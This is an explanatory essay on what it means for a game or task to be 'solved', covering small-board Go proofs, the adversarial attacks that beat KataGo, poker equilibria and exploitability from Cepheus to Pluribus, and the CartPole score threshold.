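Nobody has proved the result of perfect play in Go on the full 19-by-19 board. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016, and later programs are stronger. But by 2023 researchers had trained a program that beats one of the best of these in most games, even though a beginner can defeat the new program.

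In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying the last empty intersection next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection those stones surround. White usually gets extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. The value of a Go position is therefore a margin in points.

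Without komi, White cannot force a win on a board of any size. If White had a winning strategy, Black could pass on the first move and use that strategy, as in Shannon's version of chess with passing. This leaves open whether Black can force a win or only a tie, and how large the win would be.

### Proofs on small boards

The program MIGOS produced the first proof for the 5-by-5 board, showing that Black wins all 25 points by starting in the centre. Erik van der Werf announced the result in October 2002, and *Solving Go on small boards*, by van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk, described the program in 2003. MIGOS used alpha-beta search and stopped searching a line early when it recognised groups that the opponent could never capture.

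A win of the whole board needs only one proof, because no score can be higher, but any other value needs two. On the 5-by-6 board, for example, one proof shows that Black wins if White's komi is 3.5 points and the other shows that White wins if it is 4.5, so the value is 4.

By 2009, a program by van der Werf and Winands had solved most boards of up to 30 points (*Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*). Human experts had already published answers for several of these boards, and the program showed that four of those answers were wrong.

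| Board | Human answer | Proved in 2003–2009 | Proved under superko |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 × 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 × 5 | – | 25 | 25 |
| 4 × 7 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5 × 6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 × 10 | – | at least 6 | 8 |

On the 3-by-7 board, MIGOS also found the five-point win fairly quickly, at a depth of 23 plies. It found nothing better until it reached 39 plies, where it found that Black can win the whole board.

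The last column concerns repetition. Without a restriction, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. The basic ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that restores the previous position. Positional superko, which is part of the Chinese rules as written, forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. Under superko, the legal moves depend on the whole history of the game, so a program can't safely reuse a stored result when it reaches the same position by another route. For this reason, MIGOS used basic ko and its own rules for longer cycles.

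*Expected Work Search* (2024) reported solving the 5-by-5 board under superko in 5.25 hours on six parallel processes. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, cut this to 16 minutes on six threads of a faster machine. They proved that, subject to two smaller conditions, a stored win remains valid when the same position is reached by a new route, unless the winner would have to repeat a position from that route. Without this result, their program needed almost 6,000 times as many steps to solve the 3-by-7 board.

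Their most surprising result is for the 4 by 7 board, where Black wins by 28 points under the 2009 rules but by only 12 under superko. Both proofs are correct because they solve slightly different games. White can depart from the optimal line published in 2009 with a move that leads to a fight over a single stone. Under superko, Black may not recapture, and every other useful-looking move endangers Black's own group, so both sides pass and White's stones survive. Under the 2009 rules, Black's pass lifts the ban, so Black recaptures and takes the whole board.

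Kharma and Schintke released their program and the commands for every run. Nobody had released the programs used for the earlier solutions of 5 by 5 and larger boards, so other researchers could not rerun them.

### The 7-by-7 claim of 2015

*7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015), a message sent to a computer-Go mailing list that November, reported an analysis by Li Zhe, a Chinese professional player. Li concluded that Black wins by nine points under Japanese rules, which count surrounded territory and captures instead of stones on the board.

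Van der Werf asked whether Li had written a program that calculates the value, and apparently Li had not. Another member, who had read a machine translation of Li's article, said that Li's team had used people and computers to explore the variations, and that the result could not be proved but was about 100 per cent likely. Van der Werf pointed out that strong players had claimed to have solved the board as early as 1989, also without a strict proof.

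Li's figure was probably wrong by one point. In 2020 players working with KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, found a cut for White on the twelfth move that most earlier analyses had missed. KataGo Opening Books' *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) puts the value at eight points under Japanese rules and nine under area (Chinese) scoring. It acknowledges that this is not rigorous either, so 7 by 7 Go does not meet even the lowest of Allis's grades, which requires a proof of the value.

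Researchers have made more progress on 7-by-7 Killall-Go, but that is a different game, in which Black starts with two stones and has to capture all of White's stones. According to *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025), many experts believe White wins it.

### From 30 points to 361

The smallest unsolved square board is 6 by 6. In 2009 van der Werf and Winands expected somebody to solve it within five years. Müller's *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023) still listed it as a challenge for the near future. Kharma and Schintke estimate that their program would take at least 50 days to solve it on a machine running 192 threads, and think solving it requires a better method.

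They found that the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. At that rate, solving the 7 by 7 board would take the same machine between 3,000 and 400,000 years. The full board has 361 points, and the same extrapolation gives at least 10<sup>120</sup> steps. A trend is unreliable that far beyond the data, but a simpler calculation also gives a number too large to be feasible. Each point can be empty, black or white, which makes about 10<sup>172</sup> arrangements. The optimistic estimate for a weak solution is the square root of that, 10<sup>86</sup>, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

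The shortcuts that helped with other games are also less useful in Go. Checkers pieces leave the board during play, so the search often reached positions already solved in endgame tables. A Go board fills up, and captures reopen parts of it, so a game can have more moves than the board has points. MIGOS searched far less because it could recognise safe groups, but on a large board much of the game is over before many groups are safe.

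### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online server. It then improved the network by having it play earlier versions of itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind trained it on positions and results from games the program had played against itself.

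The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, built part of the game tree one position at a time. In each step, called a playout, the program started from the current position and repeatedly followed the move with the highest score until it reached a position not yet in the tree. It evaluated that position and used the result to update the average for each move along the route. The 2016 version also played the game out quickly from the new position and averaged the result with the value network's estimate. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most.

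Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the formula for the score. Leaving out a constant that sets the weight of the second part, it is

score = average value + probability × √(playouts through this position) ÷ (1 + playouts of this move).

The second part gives more weight to moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Suppose the program has made 100 playouts and has three moves to choose from.

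| Move | Probability | Playouts | Average value | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.086 | 0.636 |
| B | 0.299 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.405 |

The next playout tries B. Move C has been tried once, and if the best score among the other moves stays around 0.6, the program will not try C again until it has made about 160,000 playouts.

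This design beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, and a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen in May 2017. Lee's one win shows how the program's estimate of its chances of winning can be wrong. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when it estimated its chances at about 70 per cent, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87.

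### Why strong play is not a proof

The value network predicts who will win, based on the positions it was trained on. A predicted 99 per cent chance of winning doesn't include a winning line, and there is no general way to check it without playing the game out.

Searching further improves the prediction but does not remove the gap. The search averages the network's estimates, so if the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the average will be wrong too. The search also spends very little time on replies that look bad. If move C in the example is the opponent's only good answer, the search may never reveal that. Müller describes this as the main difference between a player, which can search a narrow tree for both sides, and a solver, which can't.

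Self-play has a similar limitation. A program that trains against itself learns only from the positions that its own games tend to reach. Because its opponent has the same blind spots, neither side learns to punish a mistake that both overlook. The small Chinese checkers program described earlier had this weakness. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised forms of self-play converge to unbeatable play, for example when each new version finds the best possible reply to all the earlier ones, but nobody can compute that reply in Go.

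Learned estimates can still reduce the work needed for a proof. Kharma and Schintke's solver uses a small statistical model, trained on the solver's earlier proofs, to decide where to search first. The model reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.8 on their test positions. Even large errors in the model would not affect the answer, because the solver, unlike AlphaGo, accepts a result only when it has a proof.

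### "Mastered", "cracked" and "solved"

DeepMind called its 2016 paper "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" and used "mastering" again in the title of a 2017 paper on a version that learned without human games. The word suggests great skill rather than a proof. It was still a bold choice in January 2016, when AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui but not yet faced any of the world's best players.

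"Cracked" and "solved" are used less consistently. Van der Werf used "solved" to mean a computer proof in his message of 20 October 2002, which had the subject line "5x5 Go is solved" and is quoted in the discussion under gustgr's news item, *Computer Cracks 5x5 Go*. In January 2005 the Dutch research council announced the same result in a press release headed "Computer cracks Go game", which Lim (2005) reposted in *5x5 GO IS SOLVED*. The headline omitted the board size, but the first sentence gave it. Van der Werf and Winands wrote in 2009 that 5 by 5 was "nowadays cracked in less than 15 minutes". In these early examples, both words refer to a proof on a tiny board, but in Huang's message of 2015, "weakly solved" meant a very thorough analysis.

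By 2023 some people were calling full-board Go "solved", meaning that programs played it better than humans. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attacks on KataGo, originally announced that Go had been "un-solved". A lost game cannot undo a proof, so "un-solved" makes sense only if "solved" meant unbeatable in practice.

### An attack that turned on the scoring

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor. They trained an adversary by having it play thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have taught it to play ordinary Go. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers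 started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. The computer rules used in the test leave such stones on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them.

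Critics objected that this was a win on a technicality, against a program playing as people do. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and that it had trained under these scoring rules more than any others. The reply is correct, but we learn little from the attack about how well KataGo plays Go. The attack also worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all.

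They answered the objection more convincingly in their next experiment. They changed KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new adversary against the modified program, and this adversary learned to win by capturing stones.

### The ring

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped chain of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but it keeps predicting a win with more than 99 per cent confidence until a move or so before the adversary captures the ring.

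David Wu, who developed KataGo, suggested that the network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Rings of this kind seem to have been very rare in KataGo's self-play games, so training gave the network few examples from which to learn a better method.

The adversary searched only 600 playouts for each move. The results below are against KataGo without the change to its passing.

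| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 playouts per move. Ten million playouts take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps because it sometimes reaches the capture, but until it does, KataGo evaluates each new position with the same faulty network.

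The adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing to train as KataGo. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is not a better Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points in the two games recorded on the project's page *Human games*.

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. In one of those wins, Pelrine gave the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would expect to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different program, and other players have since used similar attacks on several more. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of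 its games against Leela Zero, so the general idea transfers better than the exact moves.

### The usual opponents and every opponent

A rating measures a player's average results against the opponents it has faced, while perfect play has to hold up against every opponent, including those who play strangely. A program that has won a million games may still have an opponent that can beat it regularly, and finding one such opponent is enough to prove this weakness. The adversary's win rate therefore sets a minimum for KataGo's exploitability, which is the average amount that the most effective opponent could win against it.

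It was already clear that KataGo must have weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody can compute perfect play on a full board. They showed that at least one weakness took relatively little computation to find, was large enough to decide the game, and was simple enough for a person to exploit. Chinook's mistakes in checkers, by contrast, depended on consequences too far ahead for almost anyone to see.

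The paper title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes too far if "superhuman" describes ordinary play, where KataGo remained far ahead of professionals. But Go was not yet practically solved in Schaeffer and Lake's sense, because the 2022 version of KataGo was not reliably better than Pelrine. A long record against grandmasters, which was the evidence for Chinook, would not have revealed this weakness.

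### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers began to fix the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 47 per cent of its games against a repaired version from May 2023 that used 4,096 playouts per move.

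In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new program with a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings. The new program used a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players, or "just shy of superhuman" according to the project's page *Vision transformer*.

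They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's playouts | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
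| Nine rounds of training | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one in return, but the superko rule forbids the recapture and a dead enemy group comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

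The defences had some effect. The December 2023 version lost 65 per cent of games to the new ring attack at 4,096 playouts but only 27 per cent at 65,536, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. The separately trained attacker that won 81 per cent at 512 playouts won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack was easy, and the protection was nearly complete. But training a new attack took only a fraction of the computing used to train the defended program, from under 5 to 26 per cent in the nine-round experiment. The new rings differed from the old ones in size or in the shape of the stones inside, which hardly matters to a human defender.

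The transformer result makes the type of network an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, and suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. They also think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. In 2026 KataGo added support for transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. The 2024 experiment suggests that this change may make KataGo stronger in ordinary games without protecting it from the ring attack.

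## Poker: solved to within a margin

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, which established only a minimum for KataGo's exploitability. For one form of poker, researchers have calculated exploitability itself. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) presents a strategy for this two-player game that loses at most 0.000986 of a big blind per hand on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy completely. A hand is one deal, and the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start it. The paper uses "solved" in its title and "essentially weakly solved" in its text.

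### Perfect play on average

Chance alone changes the earlier definitions only slightly. In backgammon both players see the whole board, so every position still has a value, but that value is an average over the possible dice rolls. In 1993 Hugh Sconyers invented hypergammon, a version with three checkers a side, and then strongly solved it.

In games with hidden information, a predictable player reveals information that an opponent can use. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. Picking each option at random with equal probability guarantees an average score of zero, whatever the opponent does. Perfect play in such a game is a set of probabilities for choosing moves, and it guarantees an average result over many rounds.

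A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better on average by changing only their own strategy. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same average result, called the value of the game.

The exploitability of a strategy is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns, on average, against the opponent who does best against it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with one point for a win and one point lost for a defeat. An opponent who always picks paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, gaining 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point per round. Paper is the best reply, because always picking rock would gain nothing and always picking scissors would lose a quarter of a point per round. The value of the game is zero, so the strategy's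 exploitability is a quarter of a point per round.

An unexploitable strategy may still win nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix averages zero even against somebody who always picks rock. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) calls this opponent's error a frequency mistake, because rock is a reasonable choice made too often. In poker, an equilibrium player also profits from mistakes that lose money even against an opponent who doesn't try to exploit them, such as folding very strong cards.

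### A queen facing a bet

Kuhn poker, a 1950 game small enough to solve by hand, shows why one of Allis's grades no longer works. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and then there is one round of one-chip bets.

Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if the opponent has the jack and loses two if the opponent has the king. Folding is right if the opponent never bluffs with the jack. If the opponent always bets with either card, calling breaks even on average, which is better than folding. Calling and folding are equally good when the opponent bets the jack a third as often as the king, because one bet in four is then a bluff and calling averages 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1 chip.

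The queen's value therefore depends on what the opponent does with cards the player can't see, so backward induction has no fixed value to pass up the tree. For this reason, Bowling and colleagues consider Allis's strong solution "not well defined" in games with hidden information. The lower grades still apply. A game is ultra-weakly solved when somebody has computed its value, and weakly solved when somebody has computed an equilibrium strategy.

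### The size of the problem

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages between four rounds of betting. A player can fold, call or raise. In the limit version, raises are fixed in size and limited in number. A "heads-up" game has two players.

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em has 3.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible states, more than Connect Four and fewer than checkers. Players can't tell many of these states apart, so the relevant count is the number of decision points, each defined by what one player can see. The game has 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, or 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> after merging those that differ only in the choice of suits.

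The oldest method of finding an equilibrium lists every complete plan that each player could follow. It works for Kuhn poker, which has 12 decision points, but Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10<sup>86</sup> plans. A more compact method avoids listing the plans, and in 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used it to solve a game with 3.94 million decision points. But the memory this method needs grows with the square of the number of decision points. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had written that it was "unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker.

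### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, needs memory only in proportion to the number of decision points. Researchers introduced it in 2007. It has two copies of a program play each other, and works as follows:

1. At first, every action at every decision point is equally likely.
2. The program works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy, and subtracts what its own current mix of actions earned. It weights the difference by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point.
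3. It adds the result to a running total for the action, called its regret.
4. On the next pass, it chooses among actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals.
5. After many passes, it averages the strategies it has used.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the program starts by playing each move with equal probability, and the opponent picks paper. Rock would have lost a point and scissors would have won one, so the program switches entirely to scissors. The opponent then picks rock, and the program loses a point.

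| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after round 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Added in round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total under CFR | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Next mix under CFR | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Total under CFR+ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Next mix under CFR+ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last two rows use CFR+, a variant by Oskari Tammelin that resets negative totals to zero after every pass. Rock starts round 2 from zero instead of −1, so the strategy can play it again as soon as it proves useful. Without the reset, an action with a very negative total in a large game might take many passes to recover. In practice, CFR+ needed far less computation, and its current strategy became so good that the team could skip the averaging.

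*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) covered the theory and engineering of CFR+. Other researchers later found a gap in the proof that CFR+ approaches an equilibrium. CFR+ updates the two players in turn, and the proof relied on a theorem that does not cover this. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired the proof. The poker result did not depend on the proof, because the team also measured how exploitable its finished strategy was.

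### Nine hundred core-years

Storing the numbers in the usual way would have taken 262 terabytes. Compression reduced this to about 11, spread over the disks of 200 computers with 24 cores each. The team divided the game into 110,565 parts. One pass through all of them took about an hour, and 1,579 passes took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

Measuring a strategy's exploitability is easier than finding an equilibrium, because the strategy is fixed and a program can find the best reply to it by working back from the end of the game. The team used a fast method from 2011, which it had tested on small games and against separate calculations for simple strategies. The proof depends on this program being correct, just as the checkers and Othello proofs depend on their programs.

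Averaged over the two seats, the strategy loses at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Against any opponent, it wins an average of at least 87.7 thousandths per hand as dealer and loses an average of at most 89.7 in the other seat. The value of the game to the dealer lies between these two figures, which proves that the dealer has an advantage.

Strictly, this is not even an ultra-weak solution, because nobody knows the game's exact value. But when the players take turns as dealer, the value is zero by symmetry. The 900 core-years of computing produced a strategy that comes very close to securing that value.

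### A lifetime at the table

The team's case for "essentially" rests on an imagined opponent who plays the best possible counter-strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, every day for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand varies with a standard deviation of about five big blinds, and 1.64 standard deviations mark off the unluckiest one in 20 outcomes. The threshold is

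(1.64 × 5) ÷ √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand.

If a poker strategy loses slowly enough, even an opponent who exploits it perfectly has at least a one-in-20 chance of being behind after 70 years of play. Bowling and colleagues rounded the maximum loss rate for this to one thousandth of a big blind per game. They called heads-up limit Texas hold'em essentially solved because their strategy's loss rate was just under that threshold.

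They say a lifetime of play would be "unable to statistically differentiate" the strategy from a perfect one, which is too strong. At 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the opponent should finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. That gives the opponent about a 94 per cent chance of finishing ahead, and a little under a 50 per cent chance of finishing far enough ahead to show, by the usual 95 per cent test, that the strategy is imperfect.

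The threshold also depends on things that have little to do with how well anyone has solved the game. If luck made the results twice as variable, a strategy could be twice as exploitable and still meet it. It also assumes hands are played at a human pace, while a program playing 1,000 hands a second would get through the 61 million in 17 hours. Nobody needs to play any hands to detect the flaw, since the team had already calculated it.

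A definition of proof should not depend on the human lifespan. This proof is unaffected, because its upper limit on the strategy's losses would hold however long people lived. The lifespan only helps to decide whether that limit is small enough for the game to be called "solved". Allis's requirement of "reasonable resources" is also a matter of human convenience, but it concerns whether anyone can use a solution rather than whether anyone would notice an error. It is clearer to say that the game is solved to within a thousandth of a big blind.

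That margin is tiny in practice. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand, and professionals commonly aim to win 50 from weaker players. But the guarantee covers long-run averages, so the strategy can still lose badly over an evening. It also doesn't guarantee the largest possible winnings from a weak opponent, and it applies only to heads-up limit hold'em. *A Simple Form of Poker "Essentially" Solved*, a post on the physicist Sean Carroll's blog Preposterous Universe, notes that people hardly ever play this game.

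Later writers have often dropped the qualification. Müller lists the game as solved alongside checkers and Othello, though he quotes the lifetime definition. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes the result as "weakly solving this variant". According to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024), the strategy will at least tie in the long run against any opponent. That is true of an exact equilibrium but has not been proved for this strategy.

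### Small losses, large weaknesses

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) republished the paper with results from actual play. They matched Cepheus, the program that uses the strategy, against older programs whose exploitability they could also calculate. Both columns are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
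| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but the right opponent could have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than the 2007 version but was much more exploitable. Like KataGo's ratings, these match results are weak evidence of how much a program could lose to its strongest possible opponent. Cepheus plays to protect itself and doesn't look for the other program's weaknesses.

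The gap was even wider in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of their chips. At the stakes researchers use, the two-player game has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Programs of the time solved a much smaller game, in which similar cards and bets counted as identical, and then applied the solution to the full game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested several leading programs. The game was too large to compute the best counter-strategy, so they used a simple one. It keeps track of how likely the opponent is to hold each pair of cards, looks one action ahead, and assumes there will be no more betting after that. Because this is a legal way to play, its winnings set a minimum for exploitability. The top three programs in the 2016 computer championship had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind of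 each other. The tested programs lost several big blinds per hand to the counter-strategy, much more than they would have lost by folding every hand. Most of the weakness came from grouping cards together.

### Libratus

In January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands (Brown and Sandholm 2017). If hands are independent, a program no better than its opponents would win by this much in about one match in 5,000.

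Libratus also started from a simplified game, whose solution Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. It grouped the 2.4 billion card combinations of the last betting round into 1.25 million sets. When a hand reached the last two rounds, Libratus stopped playing from the blueprint and solved the rest of the hand again in real time, without grouping cards and with the opponent's actual bets included. Each night it also worked out replies to bet sizes that its opponents had used often but the blueprint lacked.

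Solving part of a poker hand separately is risky, because the right play depends on how the player would have acted with other cards. Libratus dealt with this by giving the opponent an imaginary choice between entering the new part of the game and taking the amount their cards were worth under the blueprint. If entering is no better than taking that amount, whichever two cards the opponent holds, the solution gives them no new way to profit.

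Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimated amounts are off by at most Δ, the re-solved strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that keeps the blueprint everywhere else. This limits the damage from re-solving, but the blueprint's own weaknesses remain, and nobody knows their size. Libratus also used a method without this guarantee when it first reached the third round. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a rival program, gives a similar theorem whose bound grows with the error in a neural network's estimates.

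The match is good evidence that two-player no-limit hold'em is solved in practice, in Schaeffer and Lake's sense, but it gives no counterpart to the figure of 0.986. The same is true of more recent programs. Provost and colleagues at the poker-training company GTO Wizard say its program has "close to zero exploitability". Their evidence is that it beat Slumbot, a former computer champion, by 194 thousandths per hand. They acknowledge that their benchmark can't detect frequency mistakes, because their program doesn't adapt to its opponents.

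Faster hardware has greatly shortened the real-time calculations. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports about 50 milliseconds per pass for the later rounds on one desktop machine, which allows hundreds of passes within a few seconds. Each calculation covers only a limited stretch of a single hand, so the speedup does little to help solve the whole game.

### When equilibrium stops protecting

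In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2019) define solving a two-player game as finding an exact equilibrium, a standard that even limit hold'em does not meet. For six players they gave up on that goal and aimed to beat elite professionals consistently.

With more than two players, following an equilibrium doesn't guarantee protection against opponents who follow a different one. Brown and Sandholm's example is a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. For three players on a clock face, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so is 2, 6 and 10. If two players choose 12 and 8 from the first equilibrium and the third chooses 6 from the second, the player at 8 has a neighbour two hours away instead of four, despite following an exact equilibrium. This can't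 happen in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, because any two equilibrium strategies also form an equilibrium with each other.

Equilibria are also much harder to find in these games, and CFR is no longer guaranteed to reach one. Pluribus still used CFR to compute its blueprint, which took eight days on one 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm put the cost of renting that computing power at about $144. During play, Pluribus searched a few steps ahead, allowing for opponents who might switch among four strategies for the rest of the hand.

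Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The range within two standard errors of that average just includes zero. Over another 10,000 hands, in which five copies of Pluribus played one professional at a time, the program won an average of 32 thousandths, with a standard error of 15. Together, the results make it likely that Pluribus was the stronger player, but they are less decisive than those for Libratus.

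### What counts as solved in 2026

For three players, researchers are still working on toy games. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) solves three-player Kuhn poker, which uses four cards, in under 2.5 seconds. No player could gain more than 1.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> by changing strategy alone. But the game has infinitely many equilibria, and if each player picks one independently, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), an exact method that took 1.1 seconds with four cards failed to finish in eight hours with five.

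Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, write that no game with more than two players has been solved in the way heads-up limit hold'em has. They provide a more modest guarantee for programs that improve a blueprint during play, as Pluribus does. It concerns the gap, which is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone:

new gap ≤ old gap + A + Θ + M + ε.

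A is the amount the improving player failed to win in this part of the game under the blueprint, and ε is how much of that amount the new strategy still fails to win. M is how much the other players could gain by replying perfectly, beyond what they were expected to win under the blueprint. Θ accounts for changes in the players' total winnings, and is zero in poker when the house takes no cut.

In three-player Kuhn poker, 80 per cent of unchecked changes widened the gap by more than a small tolerance, compared with 12 per cent in three-player Leduc. Li and Huang's program calculates the limit after each change and returns to the blueprint if the limit is too high. In their tests, this stopped every harmful change but also rejected many harmless ones, particularly in Kuhn poker, where it accepted only 41 per cent of the changes that a standard method proposed. The guarantee is relative to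 the blueprint, so a program that starts with a highly exploitable blueprint can pass every check and remain highly exploitable.

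## Machine learning tasks: "solved" as reaching a score

The team behind Cepheus had to choose how small a loss would count as solving poker, but it had first proved a limit on that loss. In machine learning, people often call a task solved as soon as a program's average score passes a chosen number, without having to prove anything about how the program would do under other conditions.

### A pole on a cart

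In CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top moves along a track. At each step the program pushes the cart left or right, and earns one point for every step until the pole tips too far, the cart runs off the edge of the screen, or 200 steps have passed. The task belongs to OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Gym's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page where users list their results, defines "solving" the task as an average reward of 195 over 100 consecutive trials.

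The maximum is 200, so a program can lose 500 points over the 100 trials and still pass. It could drop the pole halfway through five trials and do perfectly in the rest. In the later version, each trial lasts up to 500 steps and the threshold is 475, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation. A program can now drop the pole halfway through ten trials and still pass. The new threshold is lower as a share of the maximum (95 per cent instead of 97.5), but the longer trials can reveal faults that appear only after step 200. A program that lets the cart drift off the screen at step 300 would get a perfect score on the first version and fail the second.

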